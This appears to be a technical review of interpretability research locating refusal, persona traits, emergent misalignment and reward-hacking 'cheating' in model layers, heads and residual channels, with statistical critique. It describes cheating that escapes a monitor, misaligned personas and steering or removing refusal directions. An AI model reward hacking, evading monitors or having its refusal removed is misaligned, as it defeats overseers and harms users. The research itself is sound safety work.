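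It isn't clear why routing also suppresses cheating that the monitor misses. In the puzzles, a model that already earns its reward from fake tests is under little training pressure to find another trick, but this can't explain the fine-tuning result, because the data there are fixed. Absorption might explain it, since Shilov and colleagues saw unlabelled examples update mainly the deletable weights, but Ward and colleagues found no such clear separation in exploratory runs.

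The method can also delete useful skills. Ward and colleagues normally train the model part of the time with the deletable neurons switched off. When they skipped this step in six toy environments, performance on the real task fell to near zero in two. Labels also matter, since a variant that used none and started the two sets of neurons from a steering vector for cheating suppressed only about 63 per cent of the cheating.

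Even where routing worked, Ward and colleagues chose the neurons, not the residual channels. The deletable neurons can write to the residual stream in any direction, so the cheating may be spread over all its channels. Putting an alignment behaviour in one numbered residual channel would require a mask like the one for " California", and none of these studies tried that.

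## In which layers and components do alignment behaviours sit?

Researchers can usually change refusal, sycophancy or a harmful persona most strongly in a model's middle layers. They agree much less about which attention heads and neurons produce these behaviours, and findings vary with the model and the training method. Base models already contain directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and these directions still work after alignment training, which changes the refusal direction much more. Pretraining choices could therefore affect where persona traits sit, but they probably influence refusal less directly.

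### Correlations and causal tests

A difference-in-means direction separates two sets of prompts or answers, but this is only a correlation, and the direction may pick up differences in topic or style as well as the behaviour of interest. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers steer the model by adding the direction to its activations at one layer. In another causal test, activation patching, they copy some of the activations from one run into another and measure how the output changes.

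Neither test shows where a behaviour begins. Whatever a head writes to the residual stream in layer 10 is usually still there in layer 15, so steering may work at both layers.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues chose one refusal direction for each of 13 chat models, and in most models it came from a layer near the middle of the network. They left the last fifth of the layers out of the search because a direction found there might only make the model more likely to begin with a word such as "I", which starts many refusals.

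| Family | Sizes | Chosen layer / number of layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.8B, 7B, 14B, 72B | 15/24, 17/32, 23/40, 62/80 | 53–78% |
| Yi | 6B, 34B | 20/32, 37/60 | 62–63% |
| Gemma | 2B, 7B | 10/18, 14/28 | 50–56% |
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 14/32, 26/40, 21/80 | 26–65% |
| Llama 3 | 8B, 70B | 12/32, 25/80 | 31–38% |

The median depth is 56 per cent. Model family explains only part of the spread, since the three Llama 2 models range from 26 to 65 per cent. The exact layer is also partly arbitrary, because the researchers kept only the best of many candidates.

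The evidence is causal, but it comes from fully trained models. Activity at the chosen layer can control refusal, though other layers might control it almost as well.

### More than one safety direction

The average difference between harmful and harmless prompts mixes together everything that differs between them. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, separated some of these parts by examining what safety training changes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests in disguise, such as ones presented as fiction. For each layer, they then found the matrix W and offset b that best predict the activations after training from those before:

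after ≈ W × before + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. They therefore subtracted the identity from W and split the remainder into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much training had changed activity along each one.

In later layers, the first of these directions predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions in layer 14 responded to particular features of a prompt. One responded most to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and another to the name "ChatGPT" in a role-play instruction. Intervening on the smaller directions affected different parts of what the model had learned, which is some causal evidence for them. Their labels are less certain because they depend on an interpretation of the words that contributed most.

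The number of directions also varied with depth. After supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), one direction was enough to describe the change in each of the first ten layers. The number peaked around layer 20 and fell back to one at the last layer. After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the number kept rising through to the last layer. The method can only find directions that this training changed, so it would miss any way of recognising harm that the model already had.

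*HARC* (2026) measures one direction for recognising harm and another for refusal, in both the prompt and the response. The two directions were distinct in the responses of all five model families tested, but in the prompts their separation depended on the model. This evidence is correlational, since it consists of angles between directions in finished models.

Models also abstain from questions that they can't answer reliably. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, found a direction for this abstention in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Adding it during an ordinary trivia question made the models claim that the question had no answer or a false premise, whereas adding the refusal direction made them give safety reasons. The two directions overlapped only partly, but changing the abstention direction also changed how the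 models responded to harmful requests. In two of the three models, removing the overlap with refusal weakened this effect but did not eliminate it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the same two behaviours layer by layer and also treats them as sharing a component.

Developers can train a model to have several refusal directions. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested this in Llama 3 8B and two Gemma 2 models. After training, four to six of these directions could each raise the refusal rate on harmless prompts above 20 per cent, and two or three could each raise it above 90 per cent.

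The finding that changing one direction is enough to control refusal is compatible with the later studies, which describe what normally influences refusal. Signals such as harm, role-play and fictional framing could all affect a shared direction that later layers use.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy or humour. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then its opposite, and another model checks that the answers match. The vector is the difference in mean activations between the two sets of answers, averaged over the response tokens, whereas the refusal direction comes from the end of the prompt. Researchers then steer the model with the vector to test whether the direction causes the trait.

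Zeng, Emami and Choi applied the method to 53 traits in two finished models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (July 2026). They called a trait natural if the model already showed it strongly and steering added little, steerable if steering raised it from a lower level, and intractable if the method failed.

| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
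|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 5 |

The second row leaves out evil because gpt-oss-20b did not produce the examples needed to compute a vector. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the model did work, so the model had a usable direction that the usual method could not extract. Failing to extract a direction is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

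All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Steering is of little use for locating such traits, because their scores have little room to rise.

In Qwen3-8B, the best steering layer was nearly the same for most traits, most often layer 20 of 36. This is probably because layer 20 is a good place to intervene on almost anything, not because humour, sycophancy and evil each have their own machinery at that depth. By layer 20 the model has processed the text's meaning, and enough layers remain for a change to affect the output. The best steering layer may therefore be better evidence about the network than about the trait.

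### The emergent misalignment direction

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found similar directions for this behaviour in separately fine-tuned models, and a direction from one model could suppress the behaviour in another.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, also looked for shared components. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct three times, once each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each fine-tuned model, they computed the direction given by the average difference between misaligned and aligned answers. At layer 23 of 36, the fine-tuned models had moved clearly in this direction from the original model.

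They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original model, and measured how far this moved layer 23 along the direction. Of the 368 heads, the same three were among the top five for all three models, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18.

The causal test replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the original model's outputs for those heads. The control did the same with random heads from the same layers.

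| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Five heads clearly matter, but between 11 and 23 per cent of answers remained misaligned, so other components must also contribute. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The search could not find heads after layer 22. The medical model's answers defined the direction in all three models, which may make the models look more alike. All three also share a base model, so the result doesn't show that another base model would use heads at the same depth.

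*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that the persona directions involved in emergent misalignment exist before the harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answer twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as reckless and once with instructions that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected who seemed to be speaking. In each of four subject areas, Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions in the 5,120-channel residual stream. The sets from different subject areas overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random sets.

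Keeping the residual stream free of these directions during a harmful fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while doing the same with random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. Both results are strong evidence that the directions cause misaligned answers, but they come from one model, and the first intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data.

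### Does it matter which layers are trained?

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one subject and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice in other subjects. In some runs they updated the whole model, and in others only three consecutive layers.

For each pair of subjects, both rates were converted to a scale based on the bell curve and plotted against each other. The points from different runs lay close to a line. A steeper line means that unsafe behaviour spreads more readily to the other subject as the model learns it in the trained one. From medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when the last three were. Training the first three layers gave the steeper slope in 48 of 50 comparisons.

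In Qwen2.5-14B, weight decay and the size of the low-rank update (a common way to fine-tune with few parameters) changed the slope by at most 0.13. Sycophancy spread almost fully to new subjects, and the depth of the layers that learned it made no clear difference.

These are controlled training runs, so they show that depth affects how widely an unsafe behaviour spreads, but not that such behaviour normally sits in early layers. Steering Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it had the largest effect in the middle layers. Changes to weights in early layers can alter what the middle layers receive, so the weights that learn a behaviour need not be in the layer where steering along its direction works best.

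### Neurons, heads and feed-forward blocks

Several studies summarised in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) trace safety behaviour to a small part of a model. One traced safety in Llama models to about 50 attention heads. Another found that 5 per cent of neurons (single units inside feed-forward blocks) accounted for over 90 per cent of the causal effect on safety, and a third found that a single neuron could have a decisive effect.

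Llama 3 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so even 5 per cent of them would be a large number, roughly 23,000. Researchers also disagree about where safety neurons are. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) notes that some studies find them in feed-forward blocks and others in attention. *SoK* (2025) reports that they lie mostly in early and middle layers, but that intervening on any one group of layers has much less effect than intervening on all of them.

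Part of the disagreement may come from real differences between models. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned each of three base models in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about safety, and ORPO, which learns from preferred and rejected answers. They used patching to estimate how much each attention head and feed-forward block promotes or suppresses refusal.

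| Base model | Supervised | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | one head in layer 30 has the largest effect | feed-forward block in layer 31 | spread over feed-forward blocks |
| Gemma-2-9B | similar effects from all components tested | uneven, mostly feed-forward | similar effects from all components tested |
| Qwen3-8B | mostly feed-forward | mostly feed-forward | mostly feed-forward |

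The dominant attention head in the supervised Llama model suppresses refusal, so even an important "safety head" may work against the behaviour. In the supervised Gemma model, steering the strongest head barely changed how often the model answered harmful requests. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the other heads compensate. Refusal appears to be spread redundantly across heads in that model and in the ORPO version of Gemma.

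The comparison is controlled but has some limits. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so its training set had only 11,179 prompts, while the other methods had 20,000. Differences between ORPO and the other methods may therefore partly reflect the data. The rankings of components in Gemma's supervised and ORPO models were also unstable when the researchers resampled the prompts.

A layer-by-layer test in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also gives weak evidence of redundancy. Layer 12 has the largest effect on refusal of any single layer, yet intervening on all layers except 12 works as well as intervening on all of them. This evidence is weak because the residual stream copies most of what is in layer 12 into layer 13. Tests of separate heads or feed-forward blocks give better evidence because each makes its own contribution.

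One neuron can have a decisive effect on refusal even when refusal is spread widely across the network. If a neuron adds strongly to the refusal direction, a large change to it alters the input to every later layer. The neuron can then control refusal even if it supplies only a small part of the signal on ordinary prompts. A claim that a few components suffice is therefore compatible with redundancy, unless researchers also show that the rest of the network contributes little.

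### Do the layer positions agree?

| Behaviour | Model | Layer | Depth | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Llama 3 8B | 12 of 32 | 38% | effect of changing the direction (Arditi and colleagues) |
| Abstention | Llama 3.1 8B | 13 of 32 | 41% | effect of steering (Lim and colleagues) |
| Persona traits | Qwen3-8B | 20 of 36 | 56% | most frequent best layer for steering (Zeng and colleagues) |
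| Emergent misalignment | Qwen2.5-3B | 23 of 36 | 64% | shift from the original model (Haseeb and Tahir) |
| Refusal | Llama 3.1 8B, supervised or ORPO | 22–27 of 32 | 69–84% | separation of harmful and harmless prompts (Nguyen and colleagues) |

The layers in the two refusal rows are far apart, although both models are 8-billion-parameter Llamas. The models had different alignment training, but the measurements also differ. The separation between harmful and harmless prompts can keep growing after the layer where the model has enough information to refuse, so it may peak later than the best layer for steering.

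Activation patching places alignment behaviours even later in the model. In all nine of Nguyen and colleagues' models, its effect peaked in late layers. This is partly a result of the method, because the residual stream near the output already contains most of the decision, so copying it from one prompt to another also copies the answer.

The difference between middle and late layers is clearer in steering experiments. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, adding the refusal direction at layers 22 to 26 lowered the rate of harmful answers by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points for adding it at five of the layers from 27 to 40. The evidence for steerable safety directions is therefore strongest in the middle layers, though the components that turn those directions into words may sit in later layers.

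### What does the base model already contain?

If these directions already exist before alignment training, the optimizer and architecture used in pretraining could shape them as they form. If alignment training created them from nothing, those choices could influence them only through the network's general condition.

Persona vectors form early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, a model with public training records. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character named Alex and asked the model what Alex would do. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, since the method works only on a model that can write coherent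 text.

Vectors from these early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model, although they changed a good deal by the end of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). That is still far above chance, because two random directions in a stream with 4,096 channels typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude.

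Alignment training mainly changed how strongly the model expressed the traits. Steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective at the DPO stage. The results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, although most of its pretraining vectors for evil barely affected the chat version.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their aligned versions and found that the direction separating true from false statements barely changed. When applied to the activations of the Llama 3.1 8B chat model, a classifier trained on the base model judged statements about as accurately as one trained on the chat model itself, with differences of less than 4 percentage points on six datasets.

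The base model's refusal direction, by contrast, had very low similarity to those of the aligned models. Du and colleagues also added refusal directions from one version of Llama 3.1 8B to another and measured how often each version refused harmless prompts. A different developer had trained the supervised version from the same base model.

| Source of the direction | Refusals by base model | Refusals by supervised version | Refusals by Meta's chat version |
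|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Base model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| Supervised version | not tested | 100% | 98% |
| Meta's chat version | not tested | not tested | 100% |

The base model already has a direction that can make it refuse, and this direction works well in the supervised version but hardly at all in Meta's chat model. Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions transfer poorly from base to aligned models, which seems too strong given the 85 per cent result in the supervised version. They also did not rescale the added vector, so its size might help explain the poor result in the chat model.

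The supervised version's direction worked almost perfectly in Meta's chat model, even though different developers had aligned the two models. Both models may have similar refusal directions because they share a base model or because their training data was similar. In the opposite test, on harmful requests, this direction had less effect than the chat model's own, so the two directions are not fully interchangeable.

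Nguyen and colleagues provide better evidence that alignment training moves the refusal direction, because they trained the models themselves. All three methods moved it away from the base model's direction, and the reasoning method produced the most distinct direction. However, the supervised and ORPO directions in Gemma had a similarity of 0.72 to 0.8 from the middle layers onwards, so different training methods can produce closely related directions.

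The contrast with persona vectors may arise partly because the subtraction measures different things in base and chat models. A base model can recognise that a request is harmful but rarely refuses, so the difference between harmful and harmless prompts would mostly reflect harm. In a chat model, that difference would include much more refusal. The similarity between the two models' directions would then be low even if the representation of harm had not moved. The separate harm and refusal directions in *HARC* make this plausible, but testing it would require tracking both directions through alignment training.

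Alignment training can also connect an existing direction to the model's output. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) found this for the use of analogies, a writing style rather than an alignment behaviour. All seven base models had an analogy direction, and instruction training increased its effect on their output. In the Qwen2.5 base models, the direction already affected the output, so pretraining can make this connection too. Nadaf's experiments don't settle whether the same is true of the emergent misalignment directions, because they started from a model that had already been through alignment training.

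The pretraining optimizer could affect persona directions directly, because they form while it is shaping the whole network. Alignment training has more influence on the final refusal direction, but the outlier channels left by pretraining could still influence which channels that direction uses.

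## Is an alignment direction concentrated in a few channels?

The refusal direction is mostly spread across many channels. In four chat models, it is spread over the residual stream about as widely as a random direction would be, apart from one to eight channels with unusually large weights. Those few channels could still account for a good part of the direction in some models. For persona and misalignment directions, researchers have counted how many directions matter, but not how many channels each direction uses.

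The measurements are easy to misread because a random direction looks fairly sparse without a baseline, and one noisy outlier channel can make an evenly spread direction look concentrated.

### How concentrated is a random direction?

Axis concentration measures how much of a direction's squared length lies in its largest channels, compared with a random direction. The squared length is the sum of the squared channel weights, so each channel contributes a share.

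To make a random direction, we can draw each channel's weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Many weights will be close to zero, and squaring makes them smaller still. Suppose we keep only the channels whose weight is larger than some cut-off t, ignoring signs. In a wide model,

share of channels kept = P(|z| > t)

share of squared length kept = P(|z| > t) + 2t × φ(t)

Here z is a draw from the bell curve, P is a probability, and φ(t) is the height of the curve at t. At t = 0.593, the share of channels is 0.553 and the extra term is 0.397, for a total of 0.95. A random direction therefore needs about 55 per cent of its channels to hold 95 per cent of its squared length.

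| Share of squared length | Channels a random direction needs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 95% | 55% |

A direction with equal weight on every channel would need 95 per cent of the channels. A reader who uses that figure as the baseline will mistake 55 per cent for sparsity.

### The refusal direction in four models

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-in-means refusal direction for each of four finished chat models and counted how many channels held 95 per cent of each direction's squared length. The 90 per cent column below follows from figures they give for the remaining channels.

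| Model | Channels holding 90% | Channels holding 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.1% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.8% | 53.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 43.4% | 54.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 43.4% | 54.3% |
| Random direction | 44.5% | 55.3% |

Siu and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction is sparse and partly lined up with the channels, and that an arbitrary direction would not have this property. But an arbitrary direction comes within 1 to 5 percentage points of every model in the table. (One of their lists of settings gives 97.5 per cent for Qwen3-4B instead of 95. A random direction would need 64 per cent of channels for that, so the departure would be larger, but their other tables agree on 95.)

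The alignment directions differ from random ones mainly in their largest weights. The weights form a rough bell curve with a few extreme values, from one channel in Phi-4-mini to eight in Qwen3-4B. The threshold for an extreme value is about four standard deviations on a bell curve. A random direction in models of this width would have only 0.1 to 0.3 such channels on average, so chance could explain the one in Phi-4-mini but not the eight in Qwen3-4B.

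We learn very little about these extreme values by counting the channels that hold 95 per cent of the squared length. If one channel held a quarter of the squared length and the rest followed a bell curve, the direction would still need 51 per cent of its channels to reach 95 per cent, which is the figure for Gemma. If that one channel held half, the direction would still need 44 per cent.

We can run this calculation backwards to estimate the share of the squared length that lies in the extreme channels. Both columns of the table give similar estimates: 22 to 26 per cent in Gemma, about 14 per cent in Qwen, and 6 to 7 per cent in the other two models. These estimates assume that all the other weights follow a bell curve exactly. If the whole distribution is slightly heavy-tailed, the extreme channels hold less than estimated.

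A more sensitive measure is the effective number of channels:

effective channels = (sum of squared weights)² / (sum of fourth powers of weights)

For a random direction, this number is about a third of the channel count, or 768 in Gemma's 2,304-channel stream. If one channel held a quarter of the squared length, it would fall to about 16. Reporting this number, or the largest channel's share of the squared length, would show whether the refusal direction depends heavily on a few channels.

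In behavioural tests, the half of the channels with the largest components had nearly the same effect on refusal as the whole direction. We would expect this, because those channels hold 95 per cent of the direction's squared length.

Siu and colleagues also ran a control, which they take as proof that the model's own channels are special. They rotated the refusal direction at random, kept the same number of its largest channels, and found that the result had little effect on refusal. However, they did not rotate the activations. A random rotation makes a direction nearly perpendicular to the original, so they were testing a direction unrelated to refusal, which would have had little effect even with every channel included. A fair control would rotate the direction and the activations together before picking the largest channels.

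They also find that attention and feed-forward blocks do not write their largest values to the channels where the refusal direction is largest. They suggest that the direction becomes sparse only when the blocks' outputs are added together. But they looked at each block's average output on harmful prompts, and much of that output is probably the same on harmless prompts. The subtraction that defines the refusal direction removes this shared part, so a mismatch is not surprising.

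A channel's weight also differs from its influence on the model's output. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) ranked the channels of refusal vectors by this influence. The refusal signal was spread redundantly over many channels, but a small subset had most of the effect. Vectors from three extraction methods shared more of this subset than expected by chance, although the vectors had low to moderate overall similarity (cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42).

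This is better evidence that some channels matter more than others, but the overlap is hard to interpret because even unrelated vectors might share some high-influence channels. The later layers largely determine how strongly the output responds to a channel, and those layers are the same whichever vector a researcher adds. Comparing the refusal vectors with vectors for other behaviours would show how much of the overlap is specific to refusal.

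### How an outlier distorts the estimate

A difference-in-means direction is only an estimate, because researchers average over a limited number of prompts. If a channel varies between prompts with standard deviation σ, and each set has n prompts, the difference between the two averages has a random error of about

noise = σ × √(2/n)

With 100 prompts per set, √(2/n) is about 0.14. In a stream of 4,096 channels where one outlier channel has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have 1, the outlier adds noise of about 14 and each other channel adds about 0.14. The squares of independent errors add, so the other 4,095 channels together add 0.14 × √4,095, or about 9. The outlier therefore holds 71 per cent of the squared length of the noise.

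Now suppose the behaviour shifts the activations by a vector of length 5, spread evenly over all the channels. The estimated direction will have a squared length of about 25 + 82 + 200 = 307, and the outlier will account for about 65 per cent of it. A researcher would conclude that the behaviour sits mostly in one channel, although that channel accounts for 1/4,096 of the true direction's squared length. Reducing the outlier's noise term from about 200 to 1 would take 20,000 prompts per set.

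Ordinary noise has the opposite effect. If every channel varies equally, the noise is a random direction and moves the estimate towards the 55 per cent baseline, which makes a concentrated direction look more spread out than it is. This is probably a minor problem for refusal, which produces a strong signal, but it could matter for subtler behaviours.

The noise can be substantial. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares the activation difference for a single pair of examples with the average difference over many pairs. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, the single-pair differences were on average more than four times as long as their mean, because most of each difference cancelled out in the averaging. At a ratio of four, noise would make up about 30 per cent of the squared length of a direction estimated from 50 pairs.

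Haseeb and Tahir used 50 pairs of answers to estimate their emergent misalignment direction. In the example above, 50 answers of each kind would raise the outlier's noise from 14 to 20, although pairing answers to the same prompt may cancel some of that noise. They warn that the direction may reflect differences in content or style, a problem that more pairs would not fix.

Persona vectors have the same weakness. Averaging over each answer's tokens, as Zeng and colleagues did, smooths out variation between tokens but not between answers. A massive activation can also affect an answer's average, since a value of 2,000 at one token of a 200-token answer raises it by 10.

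How much this matters depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of models with very large activations, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance. Models whose activations grew gradually needed hundreds of directions to account for as much. We can't infer the noise in a refusal direction from these maxima, because they mostly occur at early tokens, where researchers don't measure refusal. The relevant quantity is each channel's standard deviation at the tokens where they do measure it.

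Outliers also distort comparisons between vectors. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) split cosine similarity into one contribution per channel and found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominated the total. For example, if two activation vectors both have 100 in one channel and unrelated values of +1 or −1 in 4,095 others, their cosine similarity is about 0.71. Outliers can also distort comparisons between estimated directions. Two estimates with 65 per cent of their squared length in the same noisy channel would have a similarity of about +0.65 or −0.65, even if the underlying behaviours were unrelated.

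### Standardizing the channels

The simplest remedy is to divide each channel's difference by that channel's standard deviation:

standardized difference = (average on harmful prompts − average on harmless prompts) / standard deviation

The standard deviation should come from variation within each set, so that the behaviour's own shift doesn't inflate it. In the noise example, standardizing reduces the outlier channel's noise from 14 to 0.14, the same as any other channel's. The total noise is still about 9, so the estimate remains poor, but it is no longer concentrated in one channel.

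Standardizing also separates large channels from informative ones. In the earlier example, an outlier channel that rose from 20 to 21 contributed twice as much to the refusal direction as an ordinary channel that rose from 0.5 to 1.0. If their standard deviations are 10 and 0.5, their standardized differences are 0.1 and 1, so the ordinary channel separates the two kinds of prompt much better.

The standardized direction shows which channels carry information about the behaviour, while the raw direction shows where the average activation moves. A study of where refusal sits should report both. If only the raw direction is concentrated, the concentration comes from the scale of the channels.

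Standardizing handles each channel separately, so it leaves the correlations between channels. Whitening also removes those correlations by rescaling combinations of channels until the data vary equally in every direction. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) explains that the result of standardizing depends on the coordinate system, while whitening changes along with the data under any rotation or rescaling. That makes whitening useful for finding a reliable direction but less suitable for testing whether individual channels are special. Full whitening of a 4,096-channel stream also needs more than 4,096 examples, and most refusal studies use far fewer.

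Another useful check is to shuffle the "harmful" and "harmless" labels across the prompts at random and recompute the difference. Any concentration that remains comes from noise. Researchers should attribute the concentration to refusal only if the real direction is more concentrated than the shuffled ones.

### Persona and misalignment directions

None of the persona or misalignment studies described so far reports how a direction's weight is spread across channels. The closest measurements are of how many directions a group of personas uses.

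*The Assistant Axis* (2026) computed a vector for each of several hundred roles in three models, then used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions, or components, with the most variation. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles. On ordinary chat responses, the persona components accounted for 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of all variation in the activations.

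*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gave a Qwen3 model prompts that asked it to play different personas, and measured how many directions the resulting activations used. The measure was the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (sum of variances)² / (sum of squared variances)

with one variance for each principal direction. It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and 10 if ten directions have equal shares. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the model used fewer effective directions, especially near its output.

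Neither result shows whether personas use few channels. If all the variation between personas lay along one direction, the participation ratio would be 1 whether that direction was channel 7 alone or an equal mixture of all 4,096 channels.

Outliers could affect these counts too. The analysis in *The Assistant Axis* subtracted the average role vector but, as described, did not divide each channel by its standard deviation, so a single channel that varied a lot between roles could count as a major persona direction. Researchers could test this by computing the effective number of channels for each principal direction from vectors they already have.

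*The Assistant Axis* ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on text from the chat version and found that the base model's main persona directions were nearly identical to the chat model's. If these directions are concentrated in a few channels, that concentration probably arose before alignment training.

### Do channels carry meaning at all?

The best evidence that ordinary channels carry meaning comes from language features, not alignment behaviours. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (November 2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested 12 finished language models from six families, with up to 3 billion parameters. They asked whether each model's channels match outside targets better than the axes of a randomly rotated copy do.

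The targets were human brain responses, linguistic features and channels in other models. For each target, the researchers used some of the data to find the single channel that correlated with it best, then measured the correlation on the rest. They repeated this after randomly rotating the stream, which preserves the distances between activations. They also searched for the rotation that gave the best match.

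| Target | Correlation with original channels | Correlation after random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Channels in other models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain responses to 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain responses to 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small but consistent. In each row, the original channels did better on average for all 12 models. They also did better for linguistic features, with average gains from 0.018 for grammatical correctness to 0.054 for sensory ratings of words. The best rotation did better than the original channels for every model and target, by a large margin when the target was another model or a linguistic feature and by a smaller one when it was brain data. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical", meaning that they are neither arbitrary nor a natural set of features with one meaning per channel.

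This result is compatible with the argument that channel numbers are unpredictable. The method can match channel 12 in one model to channel 700 in another, so it tests whether models develop similar channels, regardless of position. Two models that differed only in their training seed had a higher correlation (0.30) than the other pairs, but rotation reduced it by about as much.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a reason to expect no such similarity in the residual stream. It extends the rotation argument to any invertible mixing of the channels, so two idealized networks can compute the same function even if none of their residual channels match. This shows that the channels don't have to match, but training could still produce matching ones.

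De Varda and colleagues found signs of such a process. They compared pairs of Pythia models, which have public training checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The advantage of the original channels over rotated ones averaged 0.003 at the start, which was not statistically significant, and grew to 0.014 by the end of training. Most of the growth came after about 60 billion tokens. They suspect the Adam optimizer is the cause but did not train models with another optimizer. The effect also appeared in Mamba models, which do not use attention, so attention cannot be the only cause.

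Outliers may explain part of the advantage. A random rotation spreads an outlier channel's variation over every new axis. If the outlier varies enough, every rotated axis mostly measures that channel and so matches other targets poorly. The researchers excluded the first token, and sometimes the last, because extremely large activations there had inflated the results. This removes most such activations but not the outlier channels. Standardizing the channels before rotating them would be a stronger test.

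They did standardize the channels in a separate test, which comes closer to measuring axis concentration. They trained a linear model to predict each linguistic feature from the activations, then computed the kurtosis of its weights across channels. In every language model they tested, the weights were more concentrated in a few channels than they were after a random rotation. Directions for linguistic features therefore seem somewhat concentrated in a few channels. They did not test any alignment behaviour, though the same test would be straightforward to run on refusal, sycophancy or a harmful persona.

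### Directions that are special because of what they do

A direction can also be special because of its role in the model, without lining up with any channel. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) studied such directions in 18 finished models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda started with the prediction direction, which is the output matrix's vector for the token the model is about to predict. This direction changes with the predicted token. If the model is about to write "Paris", for example, it is the output vector for "Paris".

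Guda removed this direction from the activations and sorted the remaining variation between prompts into groups, ordered from most variation to least. On a set of short questions with one-token answers, the top group had only about four effective dimensions in the ten instruction-tuned models. This number did not grow with the width of the stream.

The groups also affected the output at different times. On open-ended prompts, Guda scrambled one group at every generation step, about 70 per cent of the way through the network. Scrambling the top group changed the first generated token on 64 per cent of prompts. Scrambling the next group left the first few tokens unchanged, and the text diverged at about the sixth token on average. When Guda scrambled a random set of 12 directions, the text diverged at about the 23rd token.

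The size of the disturbance may explain part of this pattern. The top group contains the most variation, so scrambling it probably moves the activations further than scrambling a random set of directions does. Guda acknowledges that the random set is not a clean control. The analysis also did not repeat the procedure with the output vectors of other tokens to test whether the predicted token is special.

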